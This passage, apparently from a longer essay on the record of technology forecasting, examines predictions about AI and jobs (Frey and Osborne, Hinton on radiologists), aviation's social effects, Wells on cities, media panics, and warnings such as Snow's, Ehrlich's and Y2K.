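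Broady and colleagues extended the test to 2024. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to 70 occupations and found that employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk ones and 6% in the medium-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. This looks better for Frey and Osborne than the earlier check, but the averages are fragile because they give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it. Employment of fashion and other models, a tiny occupation, grew by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would be a fall of about 6%. Weighting occupations by size would probably raise the high-risk average instead, because forklift drivers and similar workers, also at high risk, gained well over 100,000 jobs, while telemarketers lost about 70,000, half their total.

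The 70 occupations were not a random sample either, because they came from lists of the jobs for which Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, seemed most and least useful, judging by 200,000 conversations with users in 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, total employment rose by 4% in the jobs where Copilot seemed most useful and fell by about 1% in those where it seemed least useful. This is weak evidence about how AI will affect employment later, because the pandemic disrupted employment midway through the period and most firms had barely begun to use generative AI.

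Several occupations appear in both this study and the Bureau of Labor Statistics article, which allows a rough check on the bureau's projections for 2029.

| Occupation | Probability from Frey and Osborne | Official projection, 2019–29 | Actual change, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −14% | −51% |
| Forklift drivers and similar | 0.93 | +3% | +28% |
| Personal financial advisors | 0.58 | +4% | +29% |
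| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | −2% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +20% | −9% |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | +7% | +15% |
| Journalists | 0.07 | −11% | −6% |

Halfway through the decade, employment in most of these occupations had changed by more than the bureau expected over all ten years. In the most striking case, that of translators, the bureau knew about machine translation but expected globalisation to outweigh it. Part of the fall in translators' employment may be translators going freelance, because the bureau's projections include self-employed people and the later figures do not. Even so, forecasters with good data and no wish to shock anyone made large errors about individual occupations, as they had in the previous decade.

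### Hinton and the radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, became the standard example in this debate because of a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton expected deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and said that hospitals should stop training them. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and has not yet noticed, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

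Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do and gave advice based on that forecast. Later accounts often misreport this as a different prediction. For example, Townhall, a conservative news site, wrote that he said the profession would no longer exist within five years.

The capability forecast was partly right. By 2022, many research papers had reported that AI matched or exceeded radiologists at interpreting particular kinds of image. By the start of 2026, American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, around three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026).

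Hinton's advice was bad. The American Medical Association counted 36,493 radiologists treating patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. At the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, the number of radiologists rose from about 260 in 2016 to more than 400 by 2025, even though its radiology department used over 250 AI models. Mayo may just have been expanding, but there is no sign of a national collapse. The widely quoted figure of 26% growth is a projection for the next three decades, so it is not evidence that Hinton was wrong.

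*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technicians operate the scanners but do not interpret the results, so the shortage is consistent with a rise in scanning but has little direct bearing on Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

In a June 2026 interview that Townhall quotes, Hinton called the prediction "way early" and gave two reasons for the mistake. One was that "healthcare is elastic". When AI helps radiologists work faster, each scan costs less, so hospitals do more scans. The other was that he had not known enough about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time interpreting scans, but most radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors.

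The second reason is probably part of the explanation, but people who knew hospitals well made the same mistake. A 2016 paper in a leading radiology journal suggested that radiology might no longer exist as a specialty within a few years. The first reason is harder to judge, because it depends on how much demand rises when the price falls.

### How much extra demand would save the jobs

A simple formula gives the answer for small changes. Suppose that productivity, meaning output per worker, rises by a fraction g. Each scan then needs about g less labour. If labour makes up a share s of the cost of a scan, the cost falls by about s × g. If the price falls by the same amount, and each 1% cut in price raises demand by e%, the number of scans rises by about e × s × g. The figure e is called the elasticity of demand. Employment changes by the increase in scans minus the saving in labour per scan:

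$$\text{change in employment} \approx e\,s\,g - g = (e\,s - 1)\,g$$

If radiologists account for 40% of the cost of a scan, AI makes them 20% more productive and the elasticity of demand for scans is 1.5, employment changes by (1.5 × 0.4 − 1) × 20%, or −8%. Patients get 12% more scans, but hospitals still need fewer radiologists. With an elasticity of 3, employment would rise by 4%. The break-even elasticity is 1 divided by radiologists' share of the cost, or 2.5 here. Hinton's remark that healthcare is elastic therefore doesn't by itself explain why the jobs survived. Demand would have to be very elastic, because a radiologist's time is only part of the cost of a scan.

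Breaking even is harder if hospitals or insurers keep some of the savings. If they pass on only half, the price falls half as much and the break-even elasticity doubles to 5. Many patients do not pay for their own scans, so their demand may depend less on price than on waiting times and how readily doctors order scans.

When productivity gains are large, the effect on employment has to be calculated exactly. Suppose AI doubles the number of scans a radiologist can read, so that labour per scan falls by half and the cost of a scan falls from 100 to 80. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, demand rises to 0.8<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 1.4 times its old level. Employment then falls by about 30%, since 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Employment would hold steady only if the elasticity were about 3.1.

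Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price. The number of American radiologists had been growing by about 15% a decade since 2000, mostly before AI could have made scans cheaper, and the population was ageing. If other causes raise demand by 15% while AI reduces employment by 8%, hospitals still end up with about 6% more radiologists (1.15 × 0.92 ≈ 1.06). The rise in employment would look the same if cheaper scans had saved the jobs. Hinton's explanation is plausible, but testing it would require figures on how much AI has lowered the price of a scan and how many extra scans followed, and he gave none.

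Automation has sometimes increased employment in an industry and sometimes reduced it. The economist James Bessen found that machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew, because people who had owned few clothes bought many more when cloth became cheap. Once most people had enough clothes, further gains in productivity reduced the number of jobs. Farming similarly lost workers because people do not eat twice as much when food costs half as much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects warehouses to lose jobs too if online shopping stops growing while automation continues.

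The tasks in a job that AI doesn't do limit how far it can raise productivity. Suppose a radiologist spends half the day reading scans. If AI halves the reading time, each patient takes three-quarters as long, and productivity rises by a third. If AI does all the reading, productivity doubles, as in the case worked out above. But if AI does the other tasks too, extra demand no longer protects jobs, because hospitals can meet it without hiring anyone. The fact that radiologists still have jobs is therefore good evidence about AI that does part of a job, but not about AI that could do all of it.

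### Young workers in 2026

Hinton still expects large job losses. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reported his prediction that AI would become able to replace many other jobs in 2026. Several large firms announced redundancies that year alongside plans to spend more on AI, but such announcements are a poor guide to the whole economy. American employers announced about 301,000 job cuts from January to April 2026, half as many as in the same months of 2025. Broady and colleagues cite these figures from a report by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs.

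Firms that need fewer people often stop replacing those who leave rather than lay anyone off. If AI is reducing the need for workers, the effect should appear early among young people looking for their first jobs. Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement across the workforce.

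In October the Banque de France published similar findings. Permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, while total employment showed no clear drop. Both results fit the idea that firms are using AI instead of recruiting beginners. But central banks were also raising interest rates sharply in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of the most exposed industries, such as software, had just hired unusually large numbers of people.

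Statistics Canada was more sceptical in a study that the press reported in November. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slump in recruitment would explain the fall in less exposed jobs better than AI would, but it would not so easily explain why young people in exposed jobs in France and the United States did worse than others their age. If the slump is the main cause, hiring in exposed jobs should recover when it recovers elsewhere.

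## Predicting changes in family, city and political life

If firms stop hiring beginners, employment figures for that occupation will show it. Wider effects are harder to trace because they may appear decades later, in a part of life with no obvious link to the technology. The sociologist William Fielding Ogburn made one of the most thorough attempts to predict such effects in *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), where he tried to work out how the aeroplane would change American life over the rest of the century. He had help from Jean Adams and from S. C. Gilfillan, who had expected home theatres by 1930.

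### From the aeroplane to the birth rate

Ogburn separated an invention's use, which starts when individuals adopt it, from its effects, which come later and change organisations and shared habits. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of his work, quotes this distinction from the 1946 book. Ogburn liked to use the car as an example. One driver on a city street has no particular social effect, but when tens of thousands cross the same junction there are accidents, which lead to campaigns for safer roads. He also distinguished immediate effects, on the people who make and use an invention, from derivative effects, on institutions such as the family and government. These correspond roughly to direct and wider effects.

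Duncan's *William Fielding Ogburn* (1959) describes two ways Ogburn applied these ideas. He could start with an institution and look for every invention that had affected it, or start with an invention, list its uses and trace the effects of each one. He took the second approach to radio in 1933, when he and Gilfillan listed 150 effects, and again in his book on aviation, which covers 21 areas of life, including religion, crime, farming and international relations. The sociologist Daniel Bell later called this "quite an exhaustive list for effects from a single cause".

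Ogburn began with population: "Aviation will probably have the effect of reducing the number of births slightly." Bell picked out this passage, and Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* reproduces it. Ogburn reasoned that some couples had put off having a child to afford a car, and that others would do the same to afford an aircraft.

American births then rose from about 2.9 million in 1945 to 4.3 million in 1957. The number of cars more than doubled between 1945 and 1960, so evidently many families wanted and could afford both cars and children. Ogburn predicted only that births would be slightly lower than they would have been without aviation, so the rise doesn't refute him, but nobody could have measured an effect that small. If a million families had bought planes and one in ten of them had one child fewer as a result, there would have been 5,000 fewer births a year over twenty years, or about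 one for every 860 births in 1957.

Ogburn's prediction depended on families buying planes. Many Americans expected them to, but they did not. Time reported in 1930 that Charles Coolidge Parlin, a market researcher who had accurately forecast mergers and failures among car makers, "conservatively" expected 250,000 private planes within ten years. By 1945 the estimates ranged very widely. Some appear in the American Historical Association's pamphlet for soldiers, *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), and others in American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*. The table's figures for 1940 and 1955 include business aircraft, so they make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were.

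| Forecast | Private planes expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parlin, 1930, for 1940 | 250,000 | under 20,000 |
| Range in the soldiers' pamphlet, for five to ten years after the war | 20,000 to 450,400 | about 60,000 in 1955 |
| Civil Aeronautics Administration, 1945, for about 1955 | 400,000 to 2 million | about 60,000 |
| Saturday Evening Post, 1945, for some time after the war | 3 to 15 million | under 100,000 around 1980 |

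The optimists seemed to be right for only a few months. Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times as many as in any earlier year, and Macy's department store in New York stocked them. Sales then halved in 1947 and again in 1948, although household goods continued to sell well.

The soldiers' pamphlet had already explained why this might happen. A $2,000 plane cost about $1,000 a year to fly for 100 hours, so over seven years the owner would spend $9,000, enough to buy and run three or four good cars one after another. The plane also couldn't take the children to school. Families therefore didn't take up planes as they had cars, contrary to Ogburn's comparison, and none of the wider effects that depended on family planes happened. Airliners changed American life much more, though hardly any of their passengers had to choose between buying a plane and having a child. US airlines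 carried about 7 million passengers in 1945 and more than 900 million in 2019.

Dominick Pisano, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, is kinder to Ogburn than Bell was. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*, he calls Ogburn a voice of restraint at a time when promoters were wildly optimistic. Ogburn's use of words such as "probably" and "slightly" supports this. But those words only made his claim about births more modest, and the reasoning behind it was still weak.

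Ogburn did better with some other forecasts. In a 1934 lecture reported in *Far Better Days*, he predicted that a century later people would have fewer children and live longer. American women then had about 2.2 children each and now have about 1.6, while life expectancy has risen from about 61 to about 79. Duncan reports that Ogburn also expected average inflation-adjusted family income to double between 1950 and 2000, and it rose somewhat more. In a 1947 extract published in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he doubted that many people would buy a machine that printed a newspaper at home from a radio signal, since ordinary newspapers were cheap and people could already hear the news on the radio. A few publishers tried the idea in the late 1940s and soon gave up.

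The forecasts about children, lifespans and income all extended trends that had many causes, so Ogburn did not need to know which invention would matter. Duncan notes that Ogburn considered such trends persistent because they had many causes. Such trends can still stop for a long time. American birth rates had been falling since about 1800 when the baby boom interrupted the decline for nearly twenty years.

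### The spread of cities

Other forecasters expected aircraft to move people out of cities. In the wartime newspaper column *Aviation to Revolutionize America's Living Habits*, Baukhage reported a manufacturer's view that airliners would cruise at 400 miles an hour or more by 1965. Baukhage predicted that people would then commute a hundred miles to work and that cities' residential areas would spread out in enormous circles. According to *Development of Air Transport*, the engineer Jerome Hunsaker, who chaired the US government's aeronautics committee, told a congress in Istanbul in 1952 that American cities would shrink as people moved to the country.

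The capability forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since jets were cruising at over 500 miles an hour by 1965. Cities did spread, and some shrank at the centre. St Louis, for example, lost nearly half its residents between 1950 and 1980. But most people who left such cities moved to suburbs and drove to work. Historians usually attribute the move to cars, new motorways, cheap mortgages and the wish of many white families to live apart from black ones. Baukhage and Hunsaker had therefore predicted part of the effect but misidentified its cause, much as Čapek did with the birth rate.

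The novelist H. G. Wells had predicted the same change much earlier and for a better reason. In 1901 Wells, in *Anticipations*, devoted a chapter to what he called the probable diffusion of great cities. He argued that a city can grow only as far as people are willing to travel each day. If they will travel for a time t at a speed v, the city can cover an area of

$$A = \pi (v t)^2$$

People willing to travel for an hour can spread over a circle of about 50 square miles if they walk at four miles an hour, and about 2,800 square miles if they travel at thirty. The area grows with the square of the speed, so even a moderate improvement in transport makes much more land reachable. Wells concluded that by 2000 Londoners might live almost anywhere in southern England, and that people who worked in New York and Philadelphia would be able to live in the country between Albany and Washington.

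Inner London lost more than 40% of its population between 1901 and 1981, while towns across the south-east of England grew. In 1961 the geographer Jean Gottmann described a nearly continuous urban region from Boston to Washington. Wells foresaw this wider effect, the spreading out of cities, decades ahead. He went too far when he supposed that the words "town" and "city" would become obsolete, and inner London has been growing again since the 1980s. Others overstated the change much more. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes a belief, shared by Henry Ford and the critic Lewis Mumford, that a new industrial revolution would do away with crowded cities altogether.

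Wells had an advantage over Ogburn because the cause he relied on was already at work. Railways had created suburbs for decades, and his rule about travel time had held for walkers, horses and trains and did not depend on which vehicle came next. In the same book he doubted that flying would ever seriously change transport. He was badly wrong about that, but the mistake did not undermine his forecast for cities. Wells made a great many predictions, so one success is little evidence of how reliable he was. It does show that people can sometimes predict a wider effect from a simple mechanism with a long history.

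### Guns, peace and housework

Forecasters often assume that other people won't change their behaviour in response to a new technology. In 1877 Richard Gatling recalled inventing his rapid-firing gun in the hope that one man could do the work of a hundred in battle, so that countries would no longer need large armies (quoted by Caslon Analytics). About forty years later, the countries fighting the First World War mobilised more than 60 million soldiers, and machine guns helped to kill huge numbers of them. Gatling's reasoning would have held if only one side had bought the guns and its government had wanted no more firepower than before.

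Predictions that a technology will bring peace tend to make a similar mistake. Baukhage thought fast air travel would bring distant peoples closer in habits and understanding, as Carty had hoped the telephone would. In 1968 the media theorist Marshall McLuhan expected computers to bring universal understanding and unity. Travel and communication did increase enormously. But governments and political movements also use them to fight, spy and spread hatred, and bombers were already destroying cities when Baukhage made his prediction.

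In a 1912 interview with Good Housekeeping, Thomas Edison predicted that electricity would turn the housewife from a domestic labourer into a domestic engineer, whose home would need much less of her attention. By the 1960s most American homes had a refrigerator, a vacuum cleaner and a washing machine. Yet in 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that the time women without paid jobs spent on housework had risen from about 52 hours a week in the 1920s to about 55 in the 1960s, and that even the time they spent on laundry had increased.

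In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained how household appliances could fail to reduce housewives' work, partly because standards rose. If a washing machine halves the work of each wash and the family changes its clothes twice as often, the weekly total stays the same. Appliances and other new products also replaced the work of people other than the housewife. Men and children had once chopped wood and carried water, and many families had paid a servant or sent their washing out. After the family bought a washing machine, the housewife did the laundry herself, and once it had a car, she drove to shops that had previously delivered.

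Cowan's account fits full-time housewives up to the 1960s, but later figures fit Edison's prediction better. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that, counting women with and without jobs, the average woman aged 25 to 54 did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005. Men in that age group did about thirteen hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. By these figures, women got much of the relief Edison promised, but most of it came more than fifty years after he spoke, and men took on part of the work.

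Economists disagree about how much of the change appliances caused. In 2005, Jeremy Greenwood and two colleagues used a mathematical model of household decisions to argue that cheaper appliances could account for more than half of the rise in married women's employment over the century. Smaller families, higher wages for women and changing attitudes to working mothers also encouraged married women to take jobs.

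### Alarm about what children read, hear and watch

Many forecasts about family life are warnings that a new medium will harm the young. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben called this recurring pattern a "Sisyphean cycle". A new medium becomes popular, adults grow alarmed, and politicians ask scientists whether it does harm. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory they can apply from one medium to the next. Before they can give a good answer, a newer medium arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

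Eighteenth-century critics warned that novels were addictive. In 1941 the doctor Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and in films. Similar warnings followed about television and then video games, usually before anyone had good evidence.

Economists later tested the fear that television made children stupid. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used the fact that television reached American cities in different years, and that this timing had little to do with how well local children were doing at school. They found in 2008 that an extra year of television before school age slightly raised later test scores, by about 0.02 standard deviations. This counts against the fear, but it is not evidence about whether television made children violent or lonely.

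People who worry about social media reply that the alarm could be right this time even if it was wrong before, and they have a point. If adults raise the alarm about every new medium, harmful or not, their alarm isn't evidence either way. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of serious harm before the complaints began should still think so afterwards. A long run of false alarms would be a reason to start from a lower figure, but this run is short, and researchers never properly tested many of the earlier fears. Social media also differ from radio in ways that might matter, because other children can reply to what a child posts and companies tailor what each child sees.

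In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge object that this figure combines all kinds of screen use and both sexes, and that the link is considerably stronger among girls who use social media heavily. Neither result establishes causation, because unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online.

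Experiments can deal with that problem. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks before the 2020 US election. Leaving Facebook improved users' emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by about 0.04, both small effects. But the participants were adults, and their friends were still online. Haidt argues that much of the harm comes from the way social media change a whole group. If so, a person who leaves alone escapes little of the harm and is also left out.

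Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) come closer to testing the effect on a group. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so they could compare campuses that already had it with those that didn't. Students' mental health got worse by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. That is good evidence of harm, though the students were mostly over 18 and the Facebook of 2004 was a much simpler product than today's social media.

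In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changed adolescents' health across the population, though this does not rule out harm to some of them. The share of American high school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 40% in 2023, but studies have not established how much of that rise social media caused. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025. Because the ban applies to whole groups of friends at once, it may provide better evidence than experiments that pay individuals to leave, if most children obey it.

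### Merton and Popper on the limits of prediction

In a 1936 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton listed several reasons why actions have unanticipated consequences. People may not know enough. They may wrongly assume that what worked before will work again, which is close to what Ogburn did with the car. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other results, or feel that their values oblige them to act regardless of the consequences. A public prediction can also change what people do.

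Merton's list helps diagnose failed predictions, but it does not show that most predictions fail. People often anticipate consequences correctly, as Wells did. Unanticipated consequences can also be good. The engineers who built early networks for sharing computers did not expect e-mail to become so popular, and most users were glad to have it.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper offered something closer to a proof that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. New knowledge strongly influences that course, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would have made it already.

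Popper said his conclusion ruled out forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge would affect the outcome, and he thought social scientists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. Forecasters can also predict that people will learn something new without knowing what it will be, as they did when they relied on Moore's law.

Popper's argument explains why Ogburn could not have foreseen some things in 1946, such as the contraceptive pill's effect on births, since scientists had not yet developed the pill. But it doesn't explain his main mistake, because aeroplanes already existed, the soldiers' pamphlet had set out what they cost, and the baby boom began without any new discovery.

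### Assigning a change to one cause

Even after a social change has happened, it is hard to say how much of it a technology caused. Gilfillan gave a good definition of the problem in 1945, which *Innovation Without the Word* quotes. An invention's effect is not everything that people did with it. One must subtract what they would have done without it, using substitutes:

$$\text{effect} = \text{what happened with the invention} - \text{what would have happened without it}$$

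Nobody can observe the second quantity, so researchers must estimate it. Gentzkow and Shapiro did this by comparing cities that got television early with cities that got it late. Such comparisons are harder when an invention reaches everywhere at about the same time, or when its effects spread from one place to another.

Ogburn knew that several causes usually combine to produce one social change, and he tried to estimate an invention's share. If the invention was one of four influences on a first change, he gave it a quarter of the credit. If six more influences then acted on a second change, he gave it a tenth, which treats all ten causes as equal. But if the first change is one of six equal influences on the second, the invention's share is a quarter of a sixth, or 1/24. Ogburn had no way of knowing which weights were right. By either method, the invention's share shrinks quickly with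 each further change, which is a good reason to doubt confident claims about remote effects.

Careful estimates of the railway's economic effect differ widely. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel calculated what it would have cost Americans in 1890 to move their goods by canal, river and wagon instead of by rail. He concluded that without railways national income would have been less than 5% lower. In 2024 Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg put the loss at about a quarter, mainly because they also counted how railways helped productive factories expand. Depending on which estimate is right, someone who predicted in 1830 that railways would make Americans a tenth richer by 1890 would have been far too optimistic or far too cautious.

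## Predicting catastrophe, and warnings that change the outcome

A predicted disaster can fail to happen for several reasons. The danger may have been smaller than the forecaster thought. The warning may have been a self-defeating forecast, which led people to prevent what it predicted. Or the danger may have been real and people were lucky. People often answer a new warning by listing old ones that came to nothing, but such a list doesn't show which reason applied in each case. To find out, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the warning, which is as hard as estimating what would have happened without an invention.

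Like other lists of famous mistakes, these leave out the warnings that came true. In 2002 a New Orleans newspaper described how a hurricane could flood the city, and Hurricane Katrina flooded it three years later. Many epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic long before Covid-19.

### Szilard, Snow and nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb years before anyone knew how to make one. In September 1933 he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard soon realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and so on. Eighty doublings would turn one neutron into about 10<sup>24</sup>. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned a patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work, and chemists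 in Berlin split uranium only at the end of 1938.

This was an excellent capability forecast. In 1939 Szilard also helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German physicists never came close to building one, but the letter helped start the American project that built the first atomic bombs.

The best-known failed forecast of nuclear disaster came from C. P. Snow, a novelist and former government scientist, in a December 1960 lecture, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. Snow said governments could agree to restrict nuclear arms, starting with a halt to tests, and accept some risk. Otherwise the arms race would speed up, other countries would join it, and within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". He called this second outcome a certainty. People often summarise the lecture as a prediction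 of near-certain nuclear war within ten years, but the forecast applied only if governments failed to restrict arms, and it covered a single accidental explosion as well as a war.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. They went on testing underground, and the two superpowers' combined stock of warheads grew from roughly 20,000 in 1960 to nearly 40,000 in 1970. China tested a bomb in 1964, within Snow's six-year limit, but most of the "several other states" he expected to have bombs by then did not. It is debatable whether the treaty met Snow's condition, because the arms race continued. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has exploded by accident.

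Snow based his certainty on statistics. If enough countries make enough bombs, he argued, some will go off. Suppose the chance of an explosion is p each year. The chance of at least one in n years is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

This does approach certainty if p stays the same for long enough, but it doesn't follow that ten years is long enough. To be 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, p would have to be about 26%. If p were 1%, the ten-year risk would be about 10%, and the world would have had about a 52% chance of avoiding an explosion from 1960 to 2026. The decades without an explosion are therefore overwhelming evidence against the rate Snow needed, but very weak evidence against a rate of 1% a year, which would still be alarming.

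Prevention probably explains part of the outcome, since governments set up a hotline, fitted locks to weapons and negotiated treaties. The best evidence for luck comes from records of accidents. Four weeks after Snow's lecture, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons laboratory engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by some accounts, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer talked him out of it. These incidents may also be evidence for prevention, because in each case some safeguard worked. The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger was always exaggerated, because leaders who remembered the Second World War had so little wish for another.

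### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment.

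About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments. They recommended matching the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 rules on these recommendations.

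Researchers have since done vast numbers of such experiments without causing any known epidemic. The scientists at Asilomar probably overestimated the danger of most of the work, but their forecast did not fail, because they had said only that they could not rule out serious harm. From the late 1970s officials relaxed the rules step by step while the number of experiments grew enormously. If the precautions had been preventing outbreaks, some outbreaks should have followed the relaxation. American government scientists also tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into gut bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus.

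This evidence covers only the experiments for which officials relaxed the rules. Governments still restrict work on the most dangerous microbes, and laboratories have accidents. An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

### Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich hedged much less. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started. He also thought it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

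Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s and 1980s, in Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but not hundreds of millions. The world's annual death rate fell from about 13 per thousand people in the late 1960s to about 10 in the early 1980s. The population has more than doubled since 1968, and food supply per person has risen.

Some lists of failed forecasts make Ehrlich's record look even worse than it was. *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union research institute EUISS, includes his prediction that American life expectancy would fall to 42 by 1980. That figure comes from a 1969 article he wrote as an imaginary history of a coming disaster, so he may not have meant it as a forecast.

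Ehrlich's own warning probably came too late to help prevent the famines he predicted, though his defenders sometimes say that warnings like his did help. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug began work on high-yielding wheat in Mexico in 1944, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, two years before Ehrlich's book came out. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Slower population growth doesn't explain the outcome either, because the world's population was still growing by nearly 2% a year in the 1970s. Ehrlich had also said that no programme could prevent the famines, so a programme that did prevent them would still have proved him wrong.

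Earlier warnings have a better claim than Ehrlich's to have changed the outcome. Fear of hunger in Asia was one reason American foundations and governments paid for crop research. According to EUISS, Ehrlich's main mistake was to project population and food needs without accounting for how people would respond to scarcity.

The fear of overpopulation also did harm. Over one year in 1976 and 1977, the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure. Indian officials had their own reasons for this policy, so it is hard to say how much Ehrlich contributed.

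### The year-2000 computer fault

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. A program working out the age of someone born in 1940 might get minus 40. Nobody knew how many systems would fail on 1 January 2000, or to what extent one failure would cause others.

Some people expected Y2K to make civilisation collapse, but official forecasts were milder. In early 1999 a US Senate committee predicted "a bump in the road" for Americans and more serious trouble abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. That September the committee was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, and thought failures there might cause a mild US economic downturn (Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*).

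The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem forecast the effects correctly for the United States but not for the rest of the world. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), describes hundreds of faults, such as late Medicare payments, credit card customers billed twice and a spy satellite system that worked poorly for a time. None caused serious disruption. Americans had spent about $100 billion on preparations, and the committee judged the spending necessary.

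The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most spending on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians worked only on their most critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many small American firms had not prepared either. If repairs had prevented a disaster, these countries and firms should have had much more trouble than well-prepared ones, but none had serious problems. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have fixed faults as they appeared, except in a few essential systems.

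The committee offered several explanations for why so few Y2K failures were reported abroad. Countries that started late had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, with tools and lessons from early starters. Multinational companies had fixed their local operations, and many organisations had staff ready to work by hand. Some faults also went unreported. Official bodies in 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many there. American analysts had also misjudged other countries. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, said they may have assumed that the rest of the world did business as Americans did (*Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*).

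Quiggin replies that Italy had plenty of computers, many of them probably older and therefore more at risk. He adds that if late starters could copy the work of others so cheaply, Australia could have done so too. His comparison with small firms is weaker because, as The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out, small firms had simpler systems and could write invoices by hand if necessary.

The country comparison is good evidence that the most cautious countries gained little from spending so much more than Italy. It does not show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because Italians did repair critical systems and the early starters had to develop the tools that others used.

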